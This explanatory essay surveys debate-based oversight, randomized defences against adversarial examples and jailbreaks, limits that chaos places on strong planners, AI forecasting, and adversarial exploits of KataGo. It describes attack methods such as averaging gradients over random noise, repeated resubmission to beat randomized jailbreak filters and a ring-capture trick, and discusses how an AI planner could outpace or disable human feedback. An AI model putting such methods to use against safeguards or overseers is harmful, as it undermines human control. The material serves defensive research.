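In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's errors. A dishonest debater may still win by splitting a false argument into so many steps that its opponent can't find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives rules under which an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent,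 provided that small errors in judging the steps don't change the conclusion. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the judge needs to read very little of the debate, for example about 23 bits if a circuit with a million logic gates could settle the question. Both results assume that the debaters play well. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses games between language models to estimate how often weaker systems could oversee one that was 400 Elo points stronger, a gap at which the weaker of two chess players scores about 1 point in 11. The estimated success rate was 52% for debate and less than 14% for each of the three other kinds of oversight tested.

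## Random noise as a defence for machine-learning systems

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures by what they show. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes to a picture too small for people to notice can make an accurate classifier mislabel it. They call the altered picture an adversarial example. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) test many classifiers against an attacker who can shift every colour value by up to 8 of its 256 levels. In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) report that attacks under a similar limit cut an undefended classifier's accuracy from 88% to 0%.

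Randomness seemed a natural defence because an attacker has to finalize each picture before the classifier randomly chooses how to process it, even if the attacker knows the whole program and all the odds. A planner is in the same position when it faces someone who decides by tossing a coin.

### How attackers average over the noise

One defence from 2018 enlarges each picture by a small random amount and places it at a random position inside a slightly larger frame, which gives about 12,500 combinations of size and position. The designers tested attacks prepared for a few fixed combinations. Under the strongest attack, the classifier was right on 32.8% of the pictures it had got right before. The designers dismissed preparing for many more combinations as "computationally impossible".

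Attackers usually work with the gradient, a calculation that shows which small change to each colour value would most increase the classifier's error. They take a small step in that direction, recalculate, and repeat. Random processing disrupts this because the gradient from one run shows only how to fool the classifier under one draw. Athalye and colleagues got around the problem by averaging:

1. Run the current picture through the defence several times, with a fresh random draw each time.
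2. Calculate the gradient for each run and take the average.
3. Change the picture slightly in the average direction, staying within the limit.
4. Repeat until the picture fools the classifier under nearly any draw.

Averaging the gradients works because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average error, so each step lowers the classifier's chance of being right over all possible draws. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) developed the method to make adversarial examples that still work when the camera angle changes.

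Averaging cut the resizing defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Another defence switched off random parts of the network, and averaging ten runs per step was enough to cut its accuracy to zero as well.

A single altered picture fooled the classifier under almost every random draw, so the attacker didn't need to guess the draw. In matching pennies, tossing the coin protects a player because no single choice by the opponent matches both heads and tails. Random processing protects a classifier only if its weaknesses differ from draw to draw.

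Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested three random defences in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*. They found that randomness could still help against attackers who didn't know the full defence. Attackers with full knowledge beat all three, though more randomness forced them to do more work or make larger changes to the input.

### Whether a random classifier can beat every fixed one

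Pinot and colleagues argued that randomness should help in principle. They treated the contest as a zero-sum game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for each change, and proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers does better. The mixture combines the fixed classifier with a second one that is a best response to the strongest attack on the first.

In one toy example, attacks succeed on 8 points. The standard remedy is adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data. Here it prevents five attacks but makes four new ones possible, leaving 7. If the defender instead uses the original classifier half the time and the second one otherwise, two of the old attacks always work, while the other six and three new ones work half the time, so an average of 6.5 attacks succeed.

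However, the later paper *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for any random classifier, some fixed classifier does at least as well when there are only two possible labels and the attacker faces no penalty for attacking. Suppose a random classifier labels a picture "cat" rather than "dog" with a probability that depends on the picture. A fixed rule can label it "cat" whenever that probability is above some threshold. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, such rules make exactly as many errors under attack as the random classifier, so at least one of them does no worse. The fixed rule may take more computation to run, because it needs to know the probability, while the random classifier needs only one draw.

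With three labels, randomness can help even if attacks carry no penalty. Suppose an attacker can blur photos of cats, dogs and foxes to make any two of the animals indistinguishable, giving three possible blurs: cat-or-dog, cat-or-fox and dog-or-fox. A fixed classifier must give each blur one label, so it can label at most one animal correctly in both of its blurs. If the three animals are equally common, the attacker can therefore limit it to being right a third of the time. A classifier that picks randomly between the two possible animals is right half the time. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases where randomizing greatly reduces the error, and identifies three conditions that the data must meet for it to help at all.

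In practice, the gains have been hard to confirm. Pinot and colleagues trained a mixture that correctly classified 55% of attacked pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. They tested it with an attack that averages over the classifiers in the mixture. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that averaging can fail against a mixture of a few very different classifiers. If fooling two classifiers takes changes in different directions, a step between those directions may fool neither.

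Their own attack goes through the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the mixture's accuracy. In one test, a mixture that had scored 61.1% under the averaging attack fell to 40.7%, below the 45.7% of a single adversarially trained classifier. The mixture did worse than the single classifier in all ten of their CIFAR-10 comparisons across network types and attack limits. These results don't disprove the theorem, because it assumes that the second classifier is an exact best response, and training a real network only approximates one.

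### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses noise differently and comes with a proof. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and gives the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, so each colour value shifts by an independent amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that no change smaller than a certain radius *R* can alter the most common answer. If the base classifier gives its most common answer with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> and the runner-up with probability *p*<sub>B</sub>, the radius is

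*R* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>B</sub>)]

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the area under the curve to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all colour values, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1.

Suppose there are two labels and 90% of the noisy copies get the right one. The worst possible classifier for the defender has a flat boundary straight across the attacker's path. Since 90% of the copies fall on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise away from the original picture. The attacker has to move the picture that far before half the copies land on the wrong side. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the distance is 0.64. The proof assumes nothing else about the classifier, so it covers every attack within that distance, including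 those that nobody has invented yet.

The results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, show how much protection this gives:

| Radius | Right, and provably safe within the radius | Right on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

These are small changes. A radius of 1 allows a change of 8 levels to about 1,000 of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture. The attacks above could shift every colour value by 8 levels, which corresponds to a radius of about 12.

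The protection doesn't depend on keeping the noise secret, because the most common answer over all possible noise is fixed for any given picture, and the random copies only estimate it. Good estimates take a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture to compute a radius with 99.9% confidence, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture. Using 100 copies to choose a label took 0.15 seconds, but the program declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker who can't change the answer may still be able to force more refusals by making the vote closer.

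### Attackers who can try again

Even a very reliable random defence fails eventually if the attacker can keep trying. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a classifier is right about a picture with probability *p* on each independent try, it is right on all *N* tries with probability *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. For *p* = 0.99 and *N* = 100, that is about 37%.

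An attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the same pictures to a fixed classifier. If the classifier gets 99 out of 100 right, it will get the same 99 right every time. A random classifier that gets each picture right 99% of the time is just as accurate on the first try, but after 100 tries at each picture it will have made at least one mistake on about 63 of the 100.

Lucas and colleagues tested this by making smoothing deterministic, fixing the random seed so that the program used the same noise for every picture. They compared this version with the random one on CIFAR-10, against an attacker who submitted the same picture repeatedly. The random version became less accurate as the number of tries grew, even when it took a vote of 100 noisy copies each time, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed the same.

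They also tested whether fixing the noise makes a classifier easier to attack with carefully altered pictures. For smoothing, the two versions were about equally strong once each vote used at least five copies. Fixing the noise also made almost no difference to a defence that adds noise and then adjusts the picture to look more like its training data. The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of model normally used to generate images:

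| Noise used by DiffPure | Right on attacked pictures |
|---|---|
| The same pattern every time | 67% |
| Two patterns in turn | 83% |
| Fresh noise every time | 88% |

DiffPure did as well when it cycled through three noise patterns as it did with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of its strength comes from removing the noise rather than from the randomness. But the drop from 88% to 67% is large, so randomness may still provide a real benefit. Alternating patterns may also have disrupted the attack without removing any weaknesses, since an attacker who knows two patterns can prepare for both.

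Later tests suggest that even the fixed version's score was too high. *ADBM* (2024) used a stronger attack designed for DiffPure and found that DiffPure was right on only 45.83% of attacked pictures. A review in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness when measuring robustness. Lucas and colleagues also complain that randomness makes it hard for defenders to tell whether an attack failed because the classifier is strong or because the noise hid a weakness.

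If the noise patterns are fixed and the attacker knows them, Cohen and colleagues' proof no longer applies, because the attacker can target those patterns instead of noise in general. However, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that a majority vote over enough patterns, drawn once and then kept, does nearly as well as the random classifier. The number of patterns needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of changes the attacker can make, so a million possible changes need about twice as many patterns as a thousand. But a vote can't improve a classifier that is right only half the time, such as the one that tosses a coin between cat and dog.

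None of this contradicts the minimax theorem, which guarantees only an average result. When an attacker needs just one success, as when trying to get a virus past a filter, the average doesn't measure what the defender cares about. A hundred attempts then form a single game, which the attacker wins by succeeding at least once, and drawing fresh noise for every attempt is a bad strategy in that game. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues study the average, and they distinguish their question from that of Lucas and colleagues in the same way.

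Limiting retries can restore the advantage of randomness. Suppose a randomised filter stops each attempt with 99% probability and blocks the sender after three failures. One sender then has about a 3% chance of getting through. If the filter were fixed and the attacker knew its program, the attacker could test a copy privately, find an input it misses, and get through on the first try. The limit has to apply jointly to everyone working together, because an attacker with 100 accounts otherwise gets 300 attempts and succeeds about 95% of the time.

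Making failure costly works too, as it does with random inspections, but a rejected upload usually costs the attacker almost nothing.

### Random defences for language models

Most of these experiments are dated because they used image classifiers much simpler than current AI systems. But researchers have applied the same ideas to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model give answers it was trained to refuse. One defence, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and combines the model's responses to decide how to answer. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), random changes to the characters at least halved the success rate of attacks at nearly every level of change tested. The method uses several copies because a single altered copy may not stop an attack.

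The original guarantee for SmoothLLM assumed that changing enough characters in the harmful part of a prompt always neutralizes it. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces "always" with a probability. It also assumes that the attacker can't see the random draws or adjust the prompt while the system is processing the randomly altered copies of it.

Retries remain a problem for this kind of defence. Suppose the random changes have an independent 80% chance of neutralizing a jailbreak in each copy, and the system follows the majority of eleven copies. The jailbreak then gets through about 1.2% of the time, so an attacker who submits it 100 times has about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once.

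Proofs like the one for smoothed images are harder to get for text, because a letter can't shift by a small fraction the way a colour can. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) therefore uses random ablation, which leaves out random parts of the prompt instead of adding noise. If an attacker controls 5 words of a 100-word prompt and each copy keeps 10 words at random, about 58% of the copies contain none of the attacker's words. The protection weakens as the attacker controls more of the prompt, so it is weakest against a user who writes the whole prompt.

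*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that accept both pictures and text, but its guarantees cover only certain changes to the picture. An attacker can get around these guarantees by changing the text.

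## Whether an unpredictable world limits a strong planner

So far the weaker side has had to supply the randomness. The world is also unpredictable in ways nobody chose, and some writers argue that this limits any planner, however capable. Their argument rests on chaos, the tendency of some systems to magnify tiny differences into large ones. Weather is the usual example. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that weather simulations looking more than about ten days ahead do worse than a guess based on the historical climate of the place.

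### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates the limit for a simplified pinball table. Three disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them. The ball rolls without friction and loses no speed when it bounces. The player launches it and hopes it will bounce between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles, and the bounce doubles the difference. If the disk has radius *R*, their paths now diverge by an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*. After crossing the gap *L* to the next disk, they are at least 2*L*/*R* times as far apart as before. Here that factor is 5, so after *N* bounces the distance between them is at least 5<sup>*N*</sup> × *d*.

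If the balls start one atom's width apart, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, they are 2.4 cm apart after 12 bounces. One could then hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it. Nobody can set up the launch much more precisely than an atom's width, because in quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

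Predictions lengthen only slowly as instruments improve, because each extra bounce requires five times the precision. Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. A planner with a million times that precision can predict about twelve.

Chaos may also make people harder to manipulate. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, though they say it is unsettled how much the brain as a whole magnifies tiny uncertainties. They also point out that a planner can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when it can't predict the details.

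### Long-range strategy and AI

Barak and Edelman make a similar argument about strategy. They expect skill at processing information to help most over medium time horizons. Over longer horizons, even the best forecasts get worse until they are no better than a simple rule of thumb, and more skill no longer helps.

Barak and Edelman cite the cognitive tests that Swedish men take on entering the army. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2, though the company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. If analytic skill were the key to long-range decisions, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%. But these scores are weak evidence about a planner far outside the human range, and companies also choose leaders for other qualities.

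Barak and Edelman also think that an AI with long-term goals should be compared with people helped by short-term AI, since those are the opponents it would face, and not with people alone, as it usually is. Short-term AI produces work that others can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a program. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI, and expect the second to have little or no advantage.

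Some of their premises are out of date because AI has progressed. They wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. They also warned that the training signal might shrink exponentially as tasks got longer. For example, if each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 38,000 gets through a hundred steps.

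Developers have since used reinforcement learning to make language models much better at mathematics and programming. Far fewer attempts fail because the models already know a great deal when this training starts. In May 2026 the language model Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game Pokémon Red in about 112,000 steps, according to *hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI trained in this way can therefore complete some long tasks. But finishing a video game doesn't show that AI can carry out a strategy over several years among people who react to it, which is the kind of planning Barak and Edelman doubted would be worthwhile.

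Chess gives a reason to doubt their comparison of the two firms. As they mention in a footnote, teams of a person and a chess program used to beat programs playing alone, but major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after programs improved sharply, presumably because the person no longer added anything. The human chief executive could also stop adding anything unless business stays much less predictable than chess. A commenter on the essay argues that an AI needs to find only one area where elaborate long-range strategy gives it a large advantage, so the argument would have to show that no such area exists.

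### Succeeding without prediction

People have landed on the Moon and fly airliners through a chaotic atmosphere, so chaos doesn't make planning useless. A defender of the argument could reply that people have already found most of the world's predictable patterns, so a better planner would have few left to find. But the pinball calculation doesn't support that claim, and scientists keep finding new patterns.

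Skilled players also avoid the chaotic parts of the game. Heninger concedes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers. They can do this repeatedly without predicting a path between the disks, so the 12-bounce limit on prediction doesn't limit their scores. Similarly, an airline can't forecast next month's storms, but it can keep spare aircraft and reroute flights when the storms arrive.

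A planner that can't avoid chaos may still be able to steer it. Someone balancing a broom on their palm can't predict which way it will tip ten seconds from now, but they keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand. Engineers call this method feedback control.

Steering also matters for manipulation. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with manipulation, which they compare to persuading a dog to give up a bone. But a person who wants the bone can offer the dog steak, and try something else if that fails, without predicting in detail what the dog will do.

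### How much a planner has to see

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, gave a basic limit on steering in the 1950s. He called it the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of different states something can be in, which one can also measure in bits. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states the law as

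*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*

where *V*(*D*) is the variety of the disturbances, *V*(*R*) is the variety of the regulator's responses, *K* is the variety absorbed by passive buffers such as thick walls, and *V*(*E*) is the variety left in whatever the regulator is trying to keep steady. Suppose a machine has 16 possible faults, each response gives a different result for each fault, and there are no buffers. An operator with four responses can't reduce the number of possible results below four. In bits, that is 4 − 2 = 2. In Ashby's phrase, which the Cybernetics Society quotes, "only variety can destroy variety".

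The advantage that the law seems to give a large and unpredictable weaker side shrinks if the planner cares only about totals, because totals have far less variety than the individual actions behind them. For example, the sequence of results from 1,000 fair coin tosses has 1,000 bits of entropy, while the number of heads has only about six.

The regulator must also know which response to use. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove that

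entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy removable without looking + bits measured

For example, suppose a coin lies under a cup, equally likely to show heads or tails, and the controller can only turn it over or leave it alone. If the controller doesn't look, neither action reduces the uncertainty. Looking once gives it one bit of information, which is enough to make sure the coin shows heads. If it could replace the coin with one glued heads up, it wouldn't need to look.

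Some unstable systems can also be stabilized without measuring them. A rigid pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. But Touchette and Lloyd show that if uncertainty grows whatever action the controller takes, then to stop this growth the controller must measure at least as many bits per step as the uncertainty would otherwise gain.

The data-rate theorem gives the exact threshold for linear systems, in which errors grow by a fixed factor at each step. If that factor is *a*, the controller needs log₂(*a*) bits per step. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that these requirements add up when errors grow in several independent directions. *Numerical approximation of the data-rate limit for state estimation under communication constraints* (Hafstein and Kawan, 2018) describes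 similar limits for tracking more complicated systems without controlling them, based on measures of how quickly a system generates uncertainty.

### Tracking the pinball

These results change what the pinball calculation implies. Suppose a camera has located the ball to within 1 mm, and the next bounce increases the uncertainty to about 5 mm. If the camera then shows which of five 1 mm strips the ball is in, the uncertainty returns to 1 mm. Identifying one strip out of five takes log₂(5), or about 2.3, bits. Glancing bounces spread the paths more, so they require somewhat more information.

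Following the ball through twelve bounces takes about 28 bits of information, whether the bounces are predicted from the launch or recorded as they happen. To predict them, the planner has to get all of those bits from one measurement with atomic precision. A camera that records every bounce gets a few bits at a time with ordinary precision, and it can keep following the ball for as long as it bounces.

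The precision the planner needs depends on how often it looks. To keep the uncertainty below 2 cm, the radius of a disk, each look must locate the ball this precisely:

| How often the planner looks | Largest error it can allow |
|---|---|
| Every bounce | 4 mm |
| Every 3 bounces | 0.16 mm |
| Every 6 bounces | 0.0013 mm |
| Every 12 bounces | less than the width of an atom |

Reacting slowly does the same damage as measuring infrequently. If a correction takes effect three bounces after the measurement, the error has grown 125-fold by then, however many bits the camera supplies.

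Being able to track the ball doesn't mean a planner can steer it. Heninger's player can't touch the ball after the launch, so unpredictability still limits the player in that game. But a planner that could nudge the ball would need very little force to steer it, because the effects of nudges grow as fast as errors do. Shifting the ball by a hundredth of a millimetre changes its position four bounces later by about 6 mm.

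The theory also applies to systems much messier than pinball. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) uses it to reduce the drag in a turbulent flow by counteracting the flow's motion at the wall.

Random disturbances raise the requirement slightly. With five possible messages per bounce, the controller could cancel the fivefold growth but couldn't also correct new errors. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that a linear system with a growth factor of 5 and random disturbances needs six possible messages.

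Noise in the link between the sensor and the controller is harder to handle. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that if the link can never deliver a message with complete certainty, very large errors stay much more common than they would be under a bell curve. If one large error would ruin a planner, it can't rely on good average control.

### When unpredictability defeats the planner

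If a planner can act, unpredictability therefore defeats it only when disturbances arrive faster than it can sense and correct them. Matching pennies against a fair coin is the extreme case, because the planner sees each toss too late to change its choice.

A chief executive who reviews the company's strategy every week can correct it about 520 times in ten years. Barak and Edelman may be right that a ten-year tree of moves and countermoves is nearly useless, but a planner with regular feedback doesn't need one. It still needs foresight for decisions it can't reverse, such as starting a war.

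Feedback also helps the weaker side. A thermostat can cancel the effect of an open window without detecting why the room is getting colder. Similarly, people who check often and respond quickly can undo a planner's small nudges without understanding its plan. The planner then has to act faster than they do, push harder than they can counteract, or disable whatever they use to respond. An AI planner may be able to observe more and react sooner than people can, so the weaker side is safest where the planner can't see what is happening or can't change it.

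### Whether AI forecasts events better than people

Some decisions depend on forecasts, and tests now compare AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. If superforecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI should stop improving at forecasting soon after it catches up with them.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that a model released in October 2024 scored 0.117 and one tested a year later scored 0.102. Superforecasters were then ahead by 0.017, about one more year of progress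 at that rate.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked slightly above them on questions from prediction markets and other forecasting sites. These questions often call for judgement about one-off events.

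Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the people who made them worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Some AI systems may also be copying the market prices they are shown. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. Dominus (2026) tested every forecaster on ForecastBench with enough results, human or AI, and found that none clearly beat the prices.

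The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' average lead per question:

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
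| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, a 20-point lead means the professionals typically gave the correct answer about 22% more probability than the AI team did. A lead of 0.26 points means about 0.3% more, a difference that could easily be due to luck. The four best individual forecasters in the summer were still human.

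The questions covered many subjects, including politics and economics. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judges that AI is now close to matching them, mainly because it can do a week's research in half an hour. To answer one question, an AI system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville works with the company that built that system.

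So stronger AI systems forecast events better than weaker ones, and the best are now about as good as the best human forecasters, but not clearly better. Most of these tests cover events only weeks or months away, so they show little about the long horizons Barak and Edelman had in mind. A direct comparison is under way in US politics, where Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) collects forecasts of the same events from political scientists, Metaculus and three AI systems.

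Nobody knows how much further AI forecasts can improve. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%. A 2010 study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues, which suggests that little more can be predicted. Alexander replies that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched.

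Even then, the gain on a single question might be modest. Alexander imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to something that will happen, and estimates that the best possible AI would give it between 54% and 62% on average. A planner with that edge would still often be wrong about individual events, but it could use the edge in thousands of decisions and correct its mistakes along the way.

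## How weak players find blind spots in stronger systems

A planner can be far better than its opponents in almost every situation and still handle a few badly. If the weaker side finds one of these blind spots and steers the contest there, it may win without planning well.

The best-studied case comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. Stones don't move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public.

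KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Before moving, it uses the network to explore possible continuations, and each step of this search is called a visit. Without any search, it plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

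KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues' program, which they call the adversary, learned by playing against KataGo:

1. The adversary started with a random network, which would have lost nearly every game against the full KataGo. It therefore first played an early version from KataGo's training history. Whenever it was winning often enough, it moved on to a later version, or to one that searched more.
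2. Each version of KataGo stayed fixed while the adversary learned from its own moves and their results.
3. When the adversary looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by asking KataGo's own network. It could ask about any position, but it couldn't see the network's inner workings.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to stop playing too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the rules KataGo had trained with, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones are doomed. The adversary left stones scattered through KataGo's territory. KataGo evaluated its position as far ahead and passed, and the adversary passed too and won on points. KataGo won three games in a sample of 250, although it put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move in every game.

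This trick worked only when KataGo searched very little. It failed completely once Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. They then trained a second adversary against the version with the new rule. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then captures the whole ring. It also beat the original KataGo:

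| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer.

Amateurs can easily beat this adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs. The adversary did no better when it searched more than 600 positions per move, so its wins don't seem to come from looking further ahead.

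KataGo loses because its network misjudges whether a ring of stones is in danger. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. More search helps a little, but KataGo uses the same network to evaluate the positions the search reaches.

In an idealized form, learning by self-play leads to a strategy that nobody can exploit, but KataGo's real training fell short of that. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect this is because KataGo only ever played an opponent with its own strength and way of choosing moves. If neither player in a practice game has learned to attack a ring, neither has much reason to learn to defend one.

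People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, learned it from records of the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the program a head start of nine stones. With that advantage, a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other players have since used the method against several top Go programs.

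But finding this blind spot took the equivalent of six years' work by one graphics processor, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many people had practised against it or used it to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness before the adversary did. After that, a person could learn the trick from a set of game records.

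### Aimed moves and random moves

The adversary's moves look bizarre, so Wang and colleagues used four simple programs to test whether any sufficiently odd play would confuse KataGo. One played random legal moves, and another played random moves as close to the edge as possible. A third filled the board in a spiral from the edge, and the last copied KataGo's moves in mirror image.

The program that played near the edge won 45% of its games as White when KataGo didn't search. None of the four programs did well once KataGo used even four visits per move, but the ring-capturing adversary still won most of its games at ten million visits per move.

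A version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training lost every game to both random programs when it played without search. With the rule against early passing, the same version lost only occasionally, and only to the mirror program. The random programs had probably won because KataGo passed too soon, a weakness that even random play could trigger.

Similar comparisons in other games also favour aimed moves. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks to continue records of chess games. They then had several attackers play against each network and try to make it attempt an illegal move. One attacker made random legal moves. Another always made the move that the network considered least likely. The directed attacker checked each of its legal moves and picked the one most likely to draw an illegal reply.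 These are the success rates against three of the networks:

| What the network learned from | Random moves | Least expected moves | Directed moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 95% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 10 million random games | 67% | 52% | 97% |
| 16 million human games | 11% | 7% | just under 40% |

Random moves worked nearly as well as directed ones against the worst network, which made mistakes almost everywhere. Directed moves had a much larger advantage against the better networks. The least expected moves did no better than random ones, so surprise alone did not help.

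Random moves did help at the start of the game. When Balogh and Jelasity started games with 60 random moves, 30 by each side, the network trained on human games became much easier to beat. Random play then succeeded 50% of the time and directed play 86%. The random opening probably led to positions unlike any the network had learned from, where it made more mistakes for either attacker to find.

Making the network itself less predictable didn't help. When it chose at random among its four most likely options at each step, the directed attacker's success rate rose to 65%. Some of those options were illegal, so the network made mistakes it would have avoided by always choosing the most likely option.

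None of these networks was a strong planner, and the directed attacker could read the network's probabilities before each move. The comparison shows how much directing the attack helps an attacker that has this information.

Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, measured the value of aiming in a different kind of attack. The attacker doesn't play the game at all. It takes away some of a player's legal options, such as raising in poker, and the player has to choose from what is left. In one set of tests, the player was a program that had learned by self-play, and it met four versions of Leduc poker, the small card game that AlphaExploitem played. The versions differed in the number of situations the player could face. The table shows its average winnings per hand:

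| Situations | All options available | Random removal | Targeted removal | Damage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.2 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 4.6 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 4.7 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 4.8 |

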